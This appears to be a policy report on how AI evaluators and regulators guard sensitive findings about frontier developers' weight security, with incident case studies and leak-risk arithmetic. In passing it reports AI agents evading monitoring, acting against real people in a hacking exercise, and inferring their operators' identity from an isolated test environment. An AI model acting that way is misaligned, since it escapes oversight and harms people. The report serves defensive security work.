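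In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws. During the same period, METR had accidentally left an internal database open to queries through a public website. The database was supposed to hold only data from public models, but some sensitive model data had ended up there.

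An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR had taken the faulty service offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the problem. The attackers had briefly tried the service before it went offline, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private. To do so, they would have had to find the right transcripts and download them without causing any error messages, which METR considered highly unlikely. Its conclusion seems sound, but METR later expanded its logging of database queries, so its earlier records may have been incomplete.

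METR called both incidents near-misses. There is no evidence from either that anyone obtained details of how a developer protects its weights. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a security lead and made plans for a full-time security engineer. This staffing is still far short of the security team RAND expects at an SL4 developer.

METR has been open about how it protects its files, so developers can check its account. Hurel and colleagues describe what the other five bodies do but not how they protect their files. A developer should ask each of those bodies for a similar account before sharing anything sensitive, and should ask specifically about staff members' personal servers and forgotten databases, which a description of official systems may leave out.

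## What AI laws send to regulators, and how it is kept secret

Outside evaluators such as METR mostly see what an AI developer agrees to show them, but a government can demand more. The European Union requires the largest developers to describe how they protect their models. California receives reports on safety incidents and on the risks of models that developers use internally. New York's law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Three proposals in Congress would give the US Commerce Department a larger role.

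| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security information | Description of the developer's security measures; reports of serious incidents | General account of how the developer secures unreleased weights; incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | General account of safety and security practices; incident reports |
| Recipient | AI Office, part of the European Commission | The public; for reports and summaries, the Office of Emergency Services | The public; for reports, an office in the Department of Financial Services |
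| Redactions | Almost none in the AI Office's copy | Allowed in published documents to protect cybersecurity | Similar to California |
| Main protection at the recipient | Duty to secure the data and delete it when no longer needed | Exemption from records requests; duty to restrict access to the summaries | Agencies may refuse records requests that would endanger computer security |

### The EU's confidentiality article

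The EU's AI Act regulates AI sold or used in the Union. Article 78 requires the authorities that apply the act to protect companies' trade secrets and other confidential information. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page extends this duty to "all parties involved", which would include an outside expert hired to examine a developer.

The article's second paragraph, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must protect it with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose.

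The limit on requests could keep some secrets out of government files, such as the names of employees with access to the weights. Like managed access at nuclear sites, it would do much less to keep monitoring gaps secret, because officials have to see the gaps to judge them.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article sets too high a threshold for regulators, partly because the act never defines "strictly necessary". A developer could use the vague wording to delay an awkward request. The post favors disclosure on confidential but enforceable terms. Such terms might settle a dispute between a company and a regulator, but they would not stop a spy who had broken into the regulator's network.

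Article 78 does not define adequate cybersecurity, and it sets no deadline for telling a developer that someone has stolen its documents. A separate 2023 EU regulation requires EU institutions to alert CERT-EU, their shared emergency team, within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. The company whose file was stolen might hear much later, as drug makers did after the European Medicines Agency breach.

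The deletion rule is better than how the US handled chemical plants' security plans, which stayed online after the program ended. But a model can remain on the market for years, and an official could argue that its security file is still needed for all that time. A fixed review date would make the rule easier to enforce.

The act gives stronger protection to law enforcement, immigration and asylum authorities. When one of them develops certain high-risk AI systems itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises. Inspectors can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may see either. AI companies do not get this protection, although a description of how a frontier developer guards its weights may be just as useful to a foreign intelligence service as the documentation of a police system.

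### Reports to the AI Office

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have additional duties under the act, including adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

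The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers computer security, physical security and insider threats. Developers must guard a model against unauthorized release, access or theft throughout its life, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the code sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

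In the report, developers have to identify which attackers their defenses are meant to stop and describe the security measures and how they achieve that goal. The code cites RAND's work on model weights as one standard for comparison. The AI Office gets the report without redactions unless a national security law requires them. Developers may have to publish a summary, but they can leave out anything that would weaken their defenses.

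A signatory has some choice about how much technical detail to put in its report. It can write that it limits outgoing data without giving the limit, or that it encrypts the weights without saying where it stores the keys. Such a report would be much less useful to a spy than the invented assessment file, but it would still reveal which attackers the developer had not prepared for. The AI Office also receives reports from several competitors, all answering the same questions, so an intruder could easily compare them.

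The AI Office can ask for more if a report is too vague. With each round of questions, the developer would probably disclose more of what is in the assessment file, and the most detailed answers might be in emails rather than in the report. The OCC breach showed how much an attacker can learn from a regulator's email. The AI Office could reduce this risk by asking its follow-up questions in a meeting at the developer's offices and recording only whether the answers were satisfactory.

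Signatories must also report serious incidents. According to BCLP, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code.

Five days after discovering a theft, a developer may not have closed the route the thief used. An incident report describing that route would then show another attacker who obtained it how to get in. The developer could initially report what the thief took and when, and explain the route after closing it. The code allows this because developers can add to their first report as they learn more.

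Even if the 2026 attacks on the Commission involved nothing from AI developers, they show that attackers are interested in the institution that receives the model reports and can get into some of its systems.

### California's published frameworks and state filings

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on publication. The 2025 law requires developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and secure unreleased model weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The requirement applies to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

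A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). For example, it could say that it removed two paragraphs on key storage for security reasons, which would inform readers without helping a thief much. The developer must keep the unredacted version for at least five years, according to a summary on LexBlog.

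California therefore does not routinely hold the most sensitive text, so an intruder in the state's network would not find it there. But no state official routinely checks the redacted passages. The law prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks, but enforcing this would require someone to first suspect that a statement was false.

Two kinds of document do go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. First, large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries could reveal some weaknesses. For example, a developer might report that its monitoring had missed an AI agent doing something forbidden, like the unpublished examples METR read at Anthropic.

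Developers also report critical safety incidents to California. A report contains only a few sentences of information: the nature and date of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that caught a spy copying its weights might not have to report it to California, though the EU code would require a report within five days.

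The narrow definition keeps descriptions of break-ins out of another government database, but it seems to do more harm than good. A state that isn't told about a theft cannot warn other developers, and a one-paragraph report that weights had been stolen would reveal very little about the developer's defenses.

The California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* requires the Office of Emergency Services to provide a confidential way to submit the risk summaries, limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and protect the summaries from unauthorized access. The law does not name a security standard the office must meet.

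The office and the state attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Officials are supposed to consider the risks to cybersecurity and trade secrets first. Each recipient stores its copy on its own network, and the office has little control over a report after sending it. The office could reduce the risk by sending a summary that does not name the developer.

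Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law has consequences for AI governance across the United States and abroad. If California stored the summaries on a computer with no network connection, other states would have a working example to copy.

### New York's reports to a financial regulator

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

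The legislature's original version would have let state officials see a developer's safety and security protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, so developers will publish their frameworks and may redact them. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

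That department also supervises banks and insurers, which must notify it of their own cybersecurity incidents. An intruder looking for a bank's incident report might therefore come across an AI developer's, or the reverse. The department could avoid this by storing the two sets of reports on separate systems with separate logins.

### What a public records exemption stops

State public records laws let people request documents from government agencies, usually without giving a reason. A foreign intelligence service could have someone file a request for an AI company's incident reports, which would cost almost nothing and break no law.

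SB 53 exempts incident reports and risk summaries from the California Public Records Act. New York's records law already lets agencies withhold information if its release would endanger their own computer security or that of an organization that shared information with them. Without such protection, developers would have good reason to write reports so vague that officials could not use them.

A public records exemption lets an agency refuse requests for a document, but it does not affect where the document is stored, who can log in to the system or whether anyone would notice a copy leaving. For example, an emergency services official who receives a risk summary by email can refuse to give it to a journalist, but an intruder who has already taken over the official's account can still read it.

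The chemical plants' security plans and the OCC's files on banks both had special legal protection, but intruders still got into the systems that held them. Legal secrecy may make an agency less careful if its staff assume that documents exempt from public disclosure are also safe from intruders.

Exemptions don't prevent accidental disclosure either. In June 2022 the California Department of Justice launched a public website of firearms statistics that accidentally exposed personal details of roughly 192,000 people who had applied for concealed-carry permits. The attorney general, who runs the department, also enforces SB 53 and may receive developers' incident reports.

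To protect exempt documents from intruders as well, an agency could add a few ordinary rules. It could forbid staff to email the documents, log each time someone opens one, and promise to tell the developer within a fixed time if the log shows that an unauthorized person opened one.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

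| Proposal | Who would examine developers | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft), from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government safety standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions |

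Who examines the developers affects where the findings would accumulate. Under FRONTIER and MONITOR, private verification organizations would hold much of them, and a spy could attack whichever had the weakest security. Under the SAFE AI Act, the findings would probably collect at the Commerce Department, so one intrusion might expose the findings on every developer.

Government evaluators who work inside a company could avoid some of this danger by reading sensitive documents on the developer's machines and leaving their notes there, as METR's team might at Anthropic. But they would have to send some information to Washington to justify blocking a model. A foreign intelligence service might also try to recruit them, since they would know the building, the staff and the daily routine. If the department moved evaluators between companies, each evaluator would learn how several developers worked.

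The evaluators would mainly test models before the company used them internally or released them, so a law could limit any review of weight security to a few people with clearances.

Sponsors have said little about how the government would protect what it learns. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, but does not mention the regulator's security. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss it in their comparison either. Summaries often leave out confidentiality clauses, so these omissions are only weak evidence about what the bills contain.

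The FRONTIER Act came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Under that draft, a Commerce Department center would write voluntary guidelines on AI security, covering threats such as tampering with models and attacks through suppliers (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). Congress could require the center to follow the relevant parts of its own guidelines when storing developers' files.

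Some protections would apply even if the final law had no confidentiality provisions. Federal employees can be prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets without authorization, and agencies can withhold companies' confidential business information from Freedom of Information Act requesters. Another law requires agencies to run security programs and report major incidents to Congress. CISA and the OCC were already subject to these rules when intruders broke into their systems, so a new AI regulator would need stricter ones.

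The proposals could also increase the number of copies of each incident report. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, was meant to set uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. A developer might then report the same incident to officials in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Washington, and a spy could steal the report from any of them. A shared form with no technical details would reduce this risk. Officials who needed more detail could read the full account at the developer's offices.

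### Changes before any federal law

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem, but it could help protect secrets by giving the Commerce Department time to build a separate system before the files arrived.

The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A developer that has to choose an auditor within weeks has little time to ask how the auditor stores its findings or who last tested the auditor's email system. The developer could still sign the contract on time and withhold any information about how it protects its model weights until it had satisfactory answers.

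The government's own testing center, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about the center's independence. Informal reporting could also create a security problem if staff emailed test results to the White House, outside the center's usual controls. There is no evidence that they have sent any developer's security details this way.

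### Break-ins at the Commerce Department and the courts

All three proposals would send information to the Commerce Department, which foreign spies have already hacked. Russian intelligence broke into it and other federal agencies during the SolarWinds campaign. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, by forging the digital tokens that Microsoft's email service used to recognize its users, so changing her password would not have kept them out. A new regulator's findings would be safer if the law kept them off the department's email.

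If the government blocked a model's release because the developer's defenses were weak, the developer might sue, and both sides would file evidence about those defenses in court. A judge can seal this evidence, but sealing, like an exemption from a records law, does not stop an intruder from stealing it. In August 2025 the federal judiciary said it was strengthening its electronic filing system after sophisticated and persistent attacks.

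The courts had already adopted a partial solution in January 2021, after the SolarWinds campaign. They began accepting highly sensitive documents only on paper or on a device such as a thumb drive, and storing them on computers with no network connection. This was less convenient for judges and lawyers, but it applied to only a small share of filings. Descriptions of how AI developers guard their weights would also be a small share of what a new regulator received, so Congress could require the same treatment for them with little inconvenience.

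## How an assessor can protect findings about weight defenses

An assessor that keeps a full account of an AI developer's defenses has to guard it against the same states that want the developer's weights. Few assessors could protect a large archive that well, but many could protect a small one. They can leave most documents with the developer, delete what they no longer need and keep the rest on a few disconnected computers. These precautions can make it harder for an assessor to reach its own conclusions, to check years later that a repair has held and to answer for its work if something goes wrong.

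### The security level an assessor needs

RAND's five security levels rank defenses by the attackers they should stop, and an assessor faces the same attackers as its client. A state willing to work for years to steal weights would also spend a few months breaking into a testing firm if the firm's files made the theft faster. An assessor that keeps the sixty-page file on an SL5 developer therefore needs SL5 protection for that file. RAND doubted in 2024 that even developers could reach SL5, and a testing firm with thirty employees has much less money to spend on security.

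Capable attacks are also getting cheaper. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI models with their safeguards switched off broke into a hardened test network for a few hundred dollars in a typical run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), though the agency said none of the weaknesses exploited were new. Prompt patching and careful logins should therefore still keep many attackers out, but an assessor can no longer assume that only a few states could afford to attack it.

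The assessor has one advantage over the developer, which is that it can fully isolate what it needs to protect. RAND assumes that a frontier model must stay online for customers, which limits how far its developer can isolate it. Customers don't need access to an assessment file, so the assessor can write it on a computer that never connects to anything and lock the computer in a safe at night. But the file is much easier to carry away than the weights, and a tester can remember much of what it says.

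The protection an assessor needs depends mostly on what it keeps. A reasonable scale might look like this:

| What the assessor keeps | What a spy would gain | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Working login to the developer's systems | A way in | Same level as the developer, and only while a test is running |
| Full assessment file | A guide to reaching the weights unnoticed | Same level as the developer |
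| Verdict and general reasons, after repairs | Hints about where the developer has been weak | Perhaps one level lower |
| Attestation | Almost nothing | SL2 |

An assessor that can't protect a full file at the developer's level should not take one home.

### Working on the developer's premises

The simplest way to avoid theft from the assessor's network is to keep the developer's secrets off it. The testers can read the network diagram in the developer's office, run their tests from there and write their notes on the developer's machines. US bank examiners can now review a bank's most sensitive documents in a similar way.

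This makes the assessor somewhat less independent, because the developer can see what the assessor is doing. If a tester opens one administrator's access records three times in a morning, the developer can guess where the next finding will come from and tidy up before the tester asks. A developer that can read draft findings can also start disputing them before the testers have finished.

Encryption can solve much of this problem if the developer stores the testers' notes and only the assessor has the key. A spy would have to steal from both to read the notes, and the developer couldn't read them. The testers would have to type their notes on their own laptop, which stays in a locked cabinet at the developer's site, because the developer could record anything they typed on its machines.

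Continuity then depends on the developer keeping the notes, which it might lose, or delete after a quarrel. The contract should specify how long the developer must keep them and let the assessor hold a fingerprint of each file to detect changes. Accountability is harder to preserve, because if someone later accuses the assessor of missing an obvious weakness, the company it criticized holds the evidence that could clear the assessor. A developer that destroyed the notes early should therefore lose its attestation.

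### Keeping a verdict and reasons

The assessor has to take some record out of the building to explain its conclusions, but that record can be much shorter than the working file. The full entry on the invented backup server names the machine, the software version and the route from the office network. The assessor could take away only this: "Finding 14. A system outside the protected area ran software with a critical known flaw. The developer updated it, and we confirmed the repair on July 2."

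A spy who stole that entry would learn that the developer had once been slow to update a server. Before the repair, even the short version would be useful to a spy, so the assessor should leave all open findings at the developer's site. Information barriers, devices designed to check nuclear warheads, would reduce the record to a pass or a fail, but a developer needs more detail than that to repair a fault.

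Keeping only a short entry weakens the assessor's independence if the developer disputes the verdict, because the assessor has to ask the developer for the full entry to defend its finding. If both sides use the same number for each finding, a new tester two years later can ask for finding 14 and see which server it concerned. The most serious drawback comes after a theft. If someone stole the weights through the backup server in September, investigators would ask whether the testers had checked every route to it, and the assessor's two-sentence entry would not include that information.

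### Dividing the file

An assessor can also divide its work so that no person or computer holds all the findings. One team examines the network, another the encryption keys and a third the monitoring. Each team keeps its notes on its own machine, and the project's leader normally sees only the verdicts.

Real attacks, however, cross the boundaries between teams. Suppose a supplier's account can reach an old server, the server sends no logs, and someone has left a key on it. Each team might report a moderate weakness, and nobody would notice that together these weaknesses open a route to the weights. The teams should therefore meet at the developer's site near the end of the assessment, combine their findings, and leave the combined findings there.

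If the assessor must keep a complete file, it can encrypt the file and divide the key among three people so that any two can open it. The key is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person's share is a different point on that line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but one share reveals nothing about the key because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. A spy would have to recruit or rob two people. If one of the three resigns or loses their share, the other two can still open the file.

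Dividing an assessment between teams has little effect on independence, but it makes responsibility less clear. When a weakness falls between two teams, each can say the other was responsible for it. One named person should sign for the whole assessment, even if that person has to return to the developer's site to see all the evidence.

### Isolation, encryption and deletion

Whatever the assessor keeps should stay on computers with no network connection. The assessor should encrypt the files and, unlike CISA, keep every copy of the keys somewhere else.

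Ordinary office software is a risk because other companies' products often connect to it. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 theft of the digital tokens that connected Drift, a sales chatbot, to companies' customer records. The thieves used the tokens to copy large volumes of those records, mainly to find passwords and access keys. A testing firm that never put findings in its customer database might still have stored a client's network contact there, or a password someone had sent.

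Disconnecting a machine from the network does not remove every clue about whose files it holds. In April 2026 Britain's AISI described putting an AI agent in a closed test environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An assessor should assume that a thief could identify the developer from usernames, file dates and folder names on an isolated machine, and remove them.

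Isolation slows the work because testers can't search old findings from home and someone has to install security updates by hand. A failed disk could also destroy the only record of an assessment, so the assessor needs a second encrypted copy in another safe. Isolation doesn't affect the assessor's independence, and investigators who need the records later can still read them by visiting the office.

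Deleting records limits what a later theft can expose. An assessor might destroy raw notes 30 days after the last repair and detailed findings after a year, and keep the short verdicts for five years. Without a schedule, people forget files. Hurel and colleagues mention a contractor that left a folder open to anyone online, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's model, though there was no evidence that anyone misused it.

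A short deletion schedule makes it harder to compare one assessment with the next, and it can also hide the assessor's mistakes. A firm that overlooked an open route to the weights would have a reason to want its notes destroyed. The assessor should not set the deletion dates alone, and any theft or dispute should suspend deletion until investigators have finished. The schedule also has to cover backups and email, or copies will remain there.

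### The Trenchant thefts

These measures do little against a trusted employee who decides to steal. Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defense contractor L3Harris, makes zero-day exploits and other hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Its products resemble the list of unpatched flaws that an SL5 testing team would compile. One of its executives, Peter Williams, stole sensitive code that Trenchant kept on a network with no internet connection.

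Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. He then moved it to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or his employer, and sent it to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. The contracts promised him more than $4 million, and he received at least $1.3 million. In one, he agreed to provide technical support for $10,000 a month. The broker resold some of the tools to at least one other buyer.

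Williams admitted to stealing eight exploit components over three years, which cost his employer $35 million. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. A confirmed way to get a frontier model's weights might be worth more to a state than any of these components, so a tester could face a similar temptation.

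Trenchant's response made matters worse. In October 2024 it learned that a foreign broker had part of one of its products. It made Williams general manager that month and put him in charge of the employee running the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant later dismissed another worker, who heard from a colleague that the company suspected him of leaking exploits. He denies leaking them. In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell another tool for $500,000, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft.

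Isolation stops an outsider from reaching a file over the internet, but Williams was allowed into the building and onto the network. An assessor would also have to block the ports on its isolated computers and allow copying only on one machine that two people operate together. Dividing the files might have limited the damage. Lawfare cites a report that Trenchant had separate exploit teams, but that does not restrict an executive who can open every team's work. An assessor's senior managers should need the same permission as everyone else to see a developer's file.

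### Vetting and rotating staff

Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined the business that became Trenchant, which would probably have counted in his favor in a background check at hiring. He has since said that anxiety, burnout, years of depression and money problems preceded his decision to steal, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. A convicted man has reason to present himself sympathetically, and most people with such troubles never steal. Still, people's circumstances change after hiring, and an assessor that checks them only once will miss those changes. Regular reviews work better if employees can admit to debts or exhaustion without expecting to lose their jobs.

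Vetting testers can threaten their independence, depending on who does it. A government that decides which testers are trustworthy can exclude those who criticize a company it favors, and a developer with a veto can exclude its own critics.

Rotating testers limits how long each person has access and helps keep them independent by preventing them from becoming too friendly with the developer. But people who leave a project still remember what they learned. If four testers assess a developer and the assessor replaces all of them every two years, twelve people rather than four will learn its defenses over six years. New testers also lack their predecessors' experience, a loss the IAEA complained of in Iran. Replacing one person at a time preserves some continuity. For accountability, contracts should require former testers to answer questions about their old findings.

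### Outside tests of the assessor

An assessor should let someone else try to break into its systems and steal what it holds. One cheap way to look for weaknesses is to use AI. In July 2026 AISI described using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. Outsiders are still necessary, because an organization's own staff tend to test the systems they know about. METR, for example, overlooked a database that an independent researcher then found open to the public.

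When an assessor hires a firm to test its security, that firm also gains knowledge worth stealing. The assessor can limit this by filling its computers with invented findings before the test and marking one file as the target. If the testers reach that file, they have shown that an attacker could reach the findings, without reading anything about a real developer. At least one test should begin inside the office, with an employee's login and a portable drive, since that is how Trenchant lost its code.

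To protect an assessor's independence, a third party should test its security. A developer that ran the test could use an embarrassing result to win an argument about a finding. Regular tests improve accountability, provided that clients see the results. A serious security failure may also interrupt the assessor's work. After the 2026 incident in which AI agents acted against real people during a hacking exercise, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and improved its security with the NCSC's help. It resumed most of its evaluations around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Pausing was sensible, but a developer that wanted to release a model in the meantime might have had to wait or go ahead without the evaluations.

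### Notice and repair agreed in advance

During the assessment, the assessor and developer can list every item in the assessor's file and what the developer would do if a spy had read it. The developer can then respond to a leak without first having to work out what the assessor knew. It could cancel the assessor's logins within an hour, replace encryption keys within a day or two, and move decoy files within a week. Rerouting a supplier's connection might take months. The developer can't move a data center, but it can plan where to add guards and sensors if the floor plan leaks.

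This list is a guide to the developer's secrets, so only the developer should hold it. The contract should also name an outside investigator, to prevent someone with access to the missing files from supervising the inquiry, as Williams did.

Early notice of a suspected breach will produce false alarms, and some developers will replace their keys unnecessarily. After a major change to the defenses, the old assessment no longer describes them, so the testers have to return. An assessor that fears losing a client may also be tempted to wait until it is certain a breach occurred. The contract can discourage this by making the penalty for late notice much larger than any penalty for the breach itself. Written deadlines make it easier to hold the assessor to account later, and they have little effect on its independence if they apply to every client.

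### The measures applied to six incidents

The table gives estimates of how each measure would have changed the loss if the organization had applied it well. These are judgments, and some could reasonably have gone the other way. For CISA, "loss" means the exposure of the files, because nobody has shown that the intruder copied them.

| Measure | FireEye: testing tools | EMA: vaccine documents and emails | CISA: chemical plants' files | OCC: supervisors' emails | NAIC: ratings and logs | Trenchant: exploits |
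|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the inspected firm's premises | No effect | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | No effect | No effect |
| Keep only a verdict and reasons | No effect | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | No effect | No effect |
| Divide the files | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Isolate and encrypt | Reduced | Reduced | Prevented | Reduced | Reduced | No effect |
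| Delete on a schedule | No effect | No effect | Prevented | Reduced | Reduced | No effect |
| Vet and rotate staff | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduced |
| Let outsiders test the organization | No effect | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Agree notice and repair steps | Reduced | No effect | Reduced | Reduced | No effect | Reduced |

CISA could have prevented its exposure by removing the files, which its inspectors no longer needed. The other organizations were still using what they lost, so most measures would still have left something to steal. For example, EMA could have read the companies' documents on the companies' own systems, but its staff would still have emailed each other about the vaccines.

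FireEye and Trenchant lost their own tools, which they could not have left with a client. FireEye followed much of the advice in the last row when it published its detection rules. Trenchant could have asked software makers to patch the flaws its stolen exploits relied on, but that would have made them useless to its government customers. Advance planning would have done little for EMA or the NAIC, because a company can't change its clinical data or a published judgment about a bond after a thief has read it. An AI developer can change its keys and close a route, so it has more to gain from early notice than a drug maker did.

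Dividing the files is the only measure that would have helped in all six cases, though it would not have prevented any of the losses. An assessor with little money should probably start with deletion and on-site work, which are cheap, but neither would stop a dishonest employee.

### When an assessment lowers the risk of theft

Even a careful assessor has some chance of a leak, so a developer should ask whether the assessment does more good than harm. An invented example shows how. Suppose a lab has a 10 percent chance each year of losing its weights. An assessment finds several faults, the lab repairs them, and the chance falls to 7 percent. But if a spy obtains the assessor's file, the chance rises to 15 percent. If *q* is the probability that the file leaks, the lab's overall risk is

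(1 − *q*) × 0.07 + *q* × 0.15 = 0.07 + 0.08*q*.

The assessment helps if this is below 0.10, so *q* must be below 0.03 ÷ 0.08, or 37.5 percent. Most assessors could probably keep it below that level.

If the file is more revealing and a leak would raise the chance of theft to 60 percent, the overall risk is 0.07 + 0.53*q*. The assessment then helps only if *q* is below about 5.7 percent, or one leak in about 18 years. After the breaches at FireEye and the OCC, a developer would want good evidence that a testing firm could protect its files that well against a state.

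In general,

highest acceptable *q* = (risk without assessment − risk after repairs) ÷ (risk after a leak − risk after repairs).

If the lab repairs nothing, the numerator of this fraction is zero, and any chance of a leak makes the assessment harmful. Fast repairs both lower the ordinary risk and make a stolen file outdated. If they reduced the risk after a leak from 60 percent to 15 percent, the lab could tolerate a leak probability of 37.5 percent instead of 5.7 percent. A developer might therefore gain more by fixing the backup server within a week than by paying for better locks at the assessor's office.

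The same arithmetic can help an assessor decide how much to keep. Suppose keeping a full file allows a thorough assessment, which leaves the lab's risk at 7 percent after repairs, but a leak of the file raises it to 60 percent. Keeping only a short record makes the assessment less thorough, so the risk after repairs is 8 percent, but a leak raises it only to 15 percent. If the chance of a leak is 1 percent, the full file is slightly better, with an overall risk of 7.5 percent against 8.1 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, the full file gives a risk of 12.3 percent, which is worse than no assessment, while the short record gives 8.7 percent. The two are equal when the chance of a leak is about 2.2 percent, so an assessor should hold the full file only if it can keep the chance of a leak below that.

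The chance of a leak also grows the longer the assessor keeps the file. Suppose the full file has a 5 percent chance of leaking each year and the building it describes doesn't change. The chance that it has leaked by the end of the third year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, and the lab's risk in that year is about 14.6 percent. If the assessor had destroyed the file after the first year, the chance of a leak would have stayed at 5 percent and the lab's risk at about 9.7 percent, making the assessment mildly useful instead of harmful.

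Nobody knows the real values, and an assessor and its client would probably disagree about them. The calculation also leaves out benefits such as giving the public and the government an honest account of a lab's security. And a state skilled enough to steal the assessor's file may have been likely to reach the weights anyway, in which case the leak added less danger than calculated. The calculation still helps identify which number an argument depends on. Two people who disagree about an assessment may agree about the assessor's security and differ only on how much a spy could do with the file.

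### One assessor for five labs

Suppose five labs have the same risks as in the 60 percent example, and each hires its own assessor with a 4 percent yearly chance of a leak, which is below the limit of 5.7 percent. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one file leaks in a year is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 percent, and the chance that all five leak is about one in ten million. If the labs instead share one equally secure assessor, the yearly chance that a single break-in exposes all five files is 4 percent. Sharing makes leaks rarer but larger, and the average number of files lost per year is 0.2 either way.

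A state that wants any frontier model needs to rob only one lab, so a leak about one lab's defenses may be enough. If five labs each use a different assessor, the state can attack the weakest assessor. One well-defended assessor for all five labs would give it fewer chances. But a leak from that assessor could expose all five labs at once, and they would then compete for the same specialists to make emergency repairs while the state chose the easiest lab to rob.

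The shared assessor's chance of a leak would probably rise above 4 percent, because an attacker would spend more to get five files than one. If the chance doubled to 8 percent, each lab's risk would be 0.07 + 0.53 × 0.08, or about 11.2 percent. The assessments would then harm all five labs, even if none of them had changed anything. But five clients can share the cost of protection. A security team of twenty would probably cost too much for an assessor with one client, while five labs would each pay for only four people.

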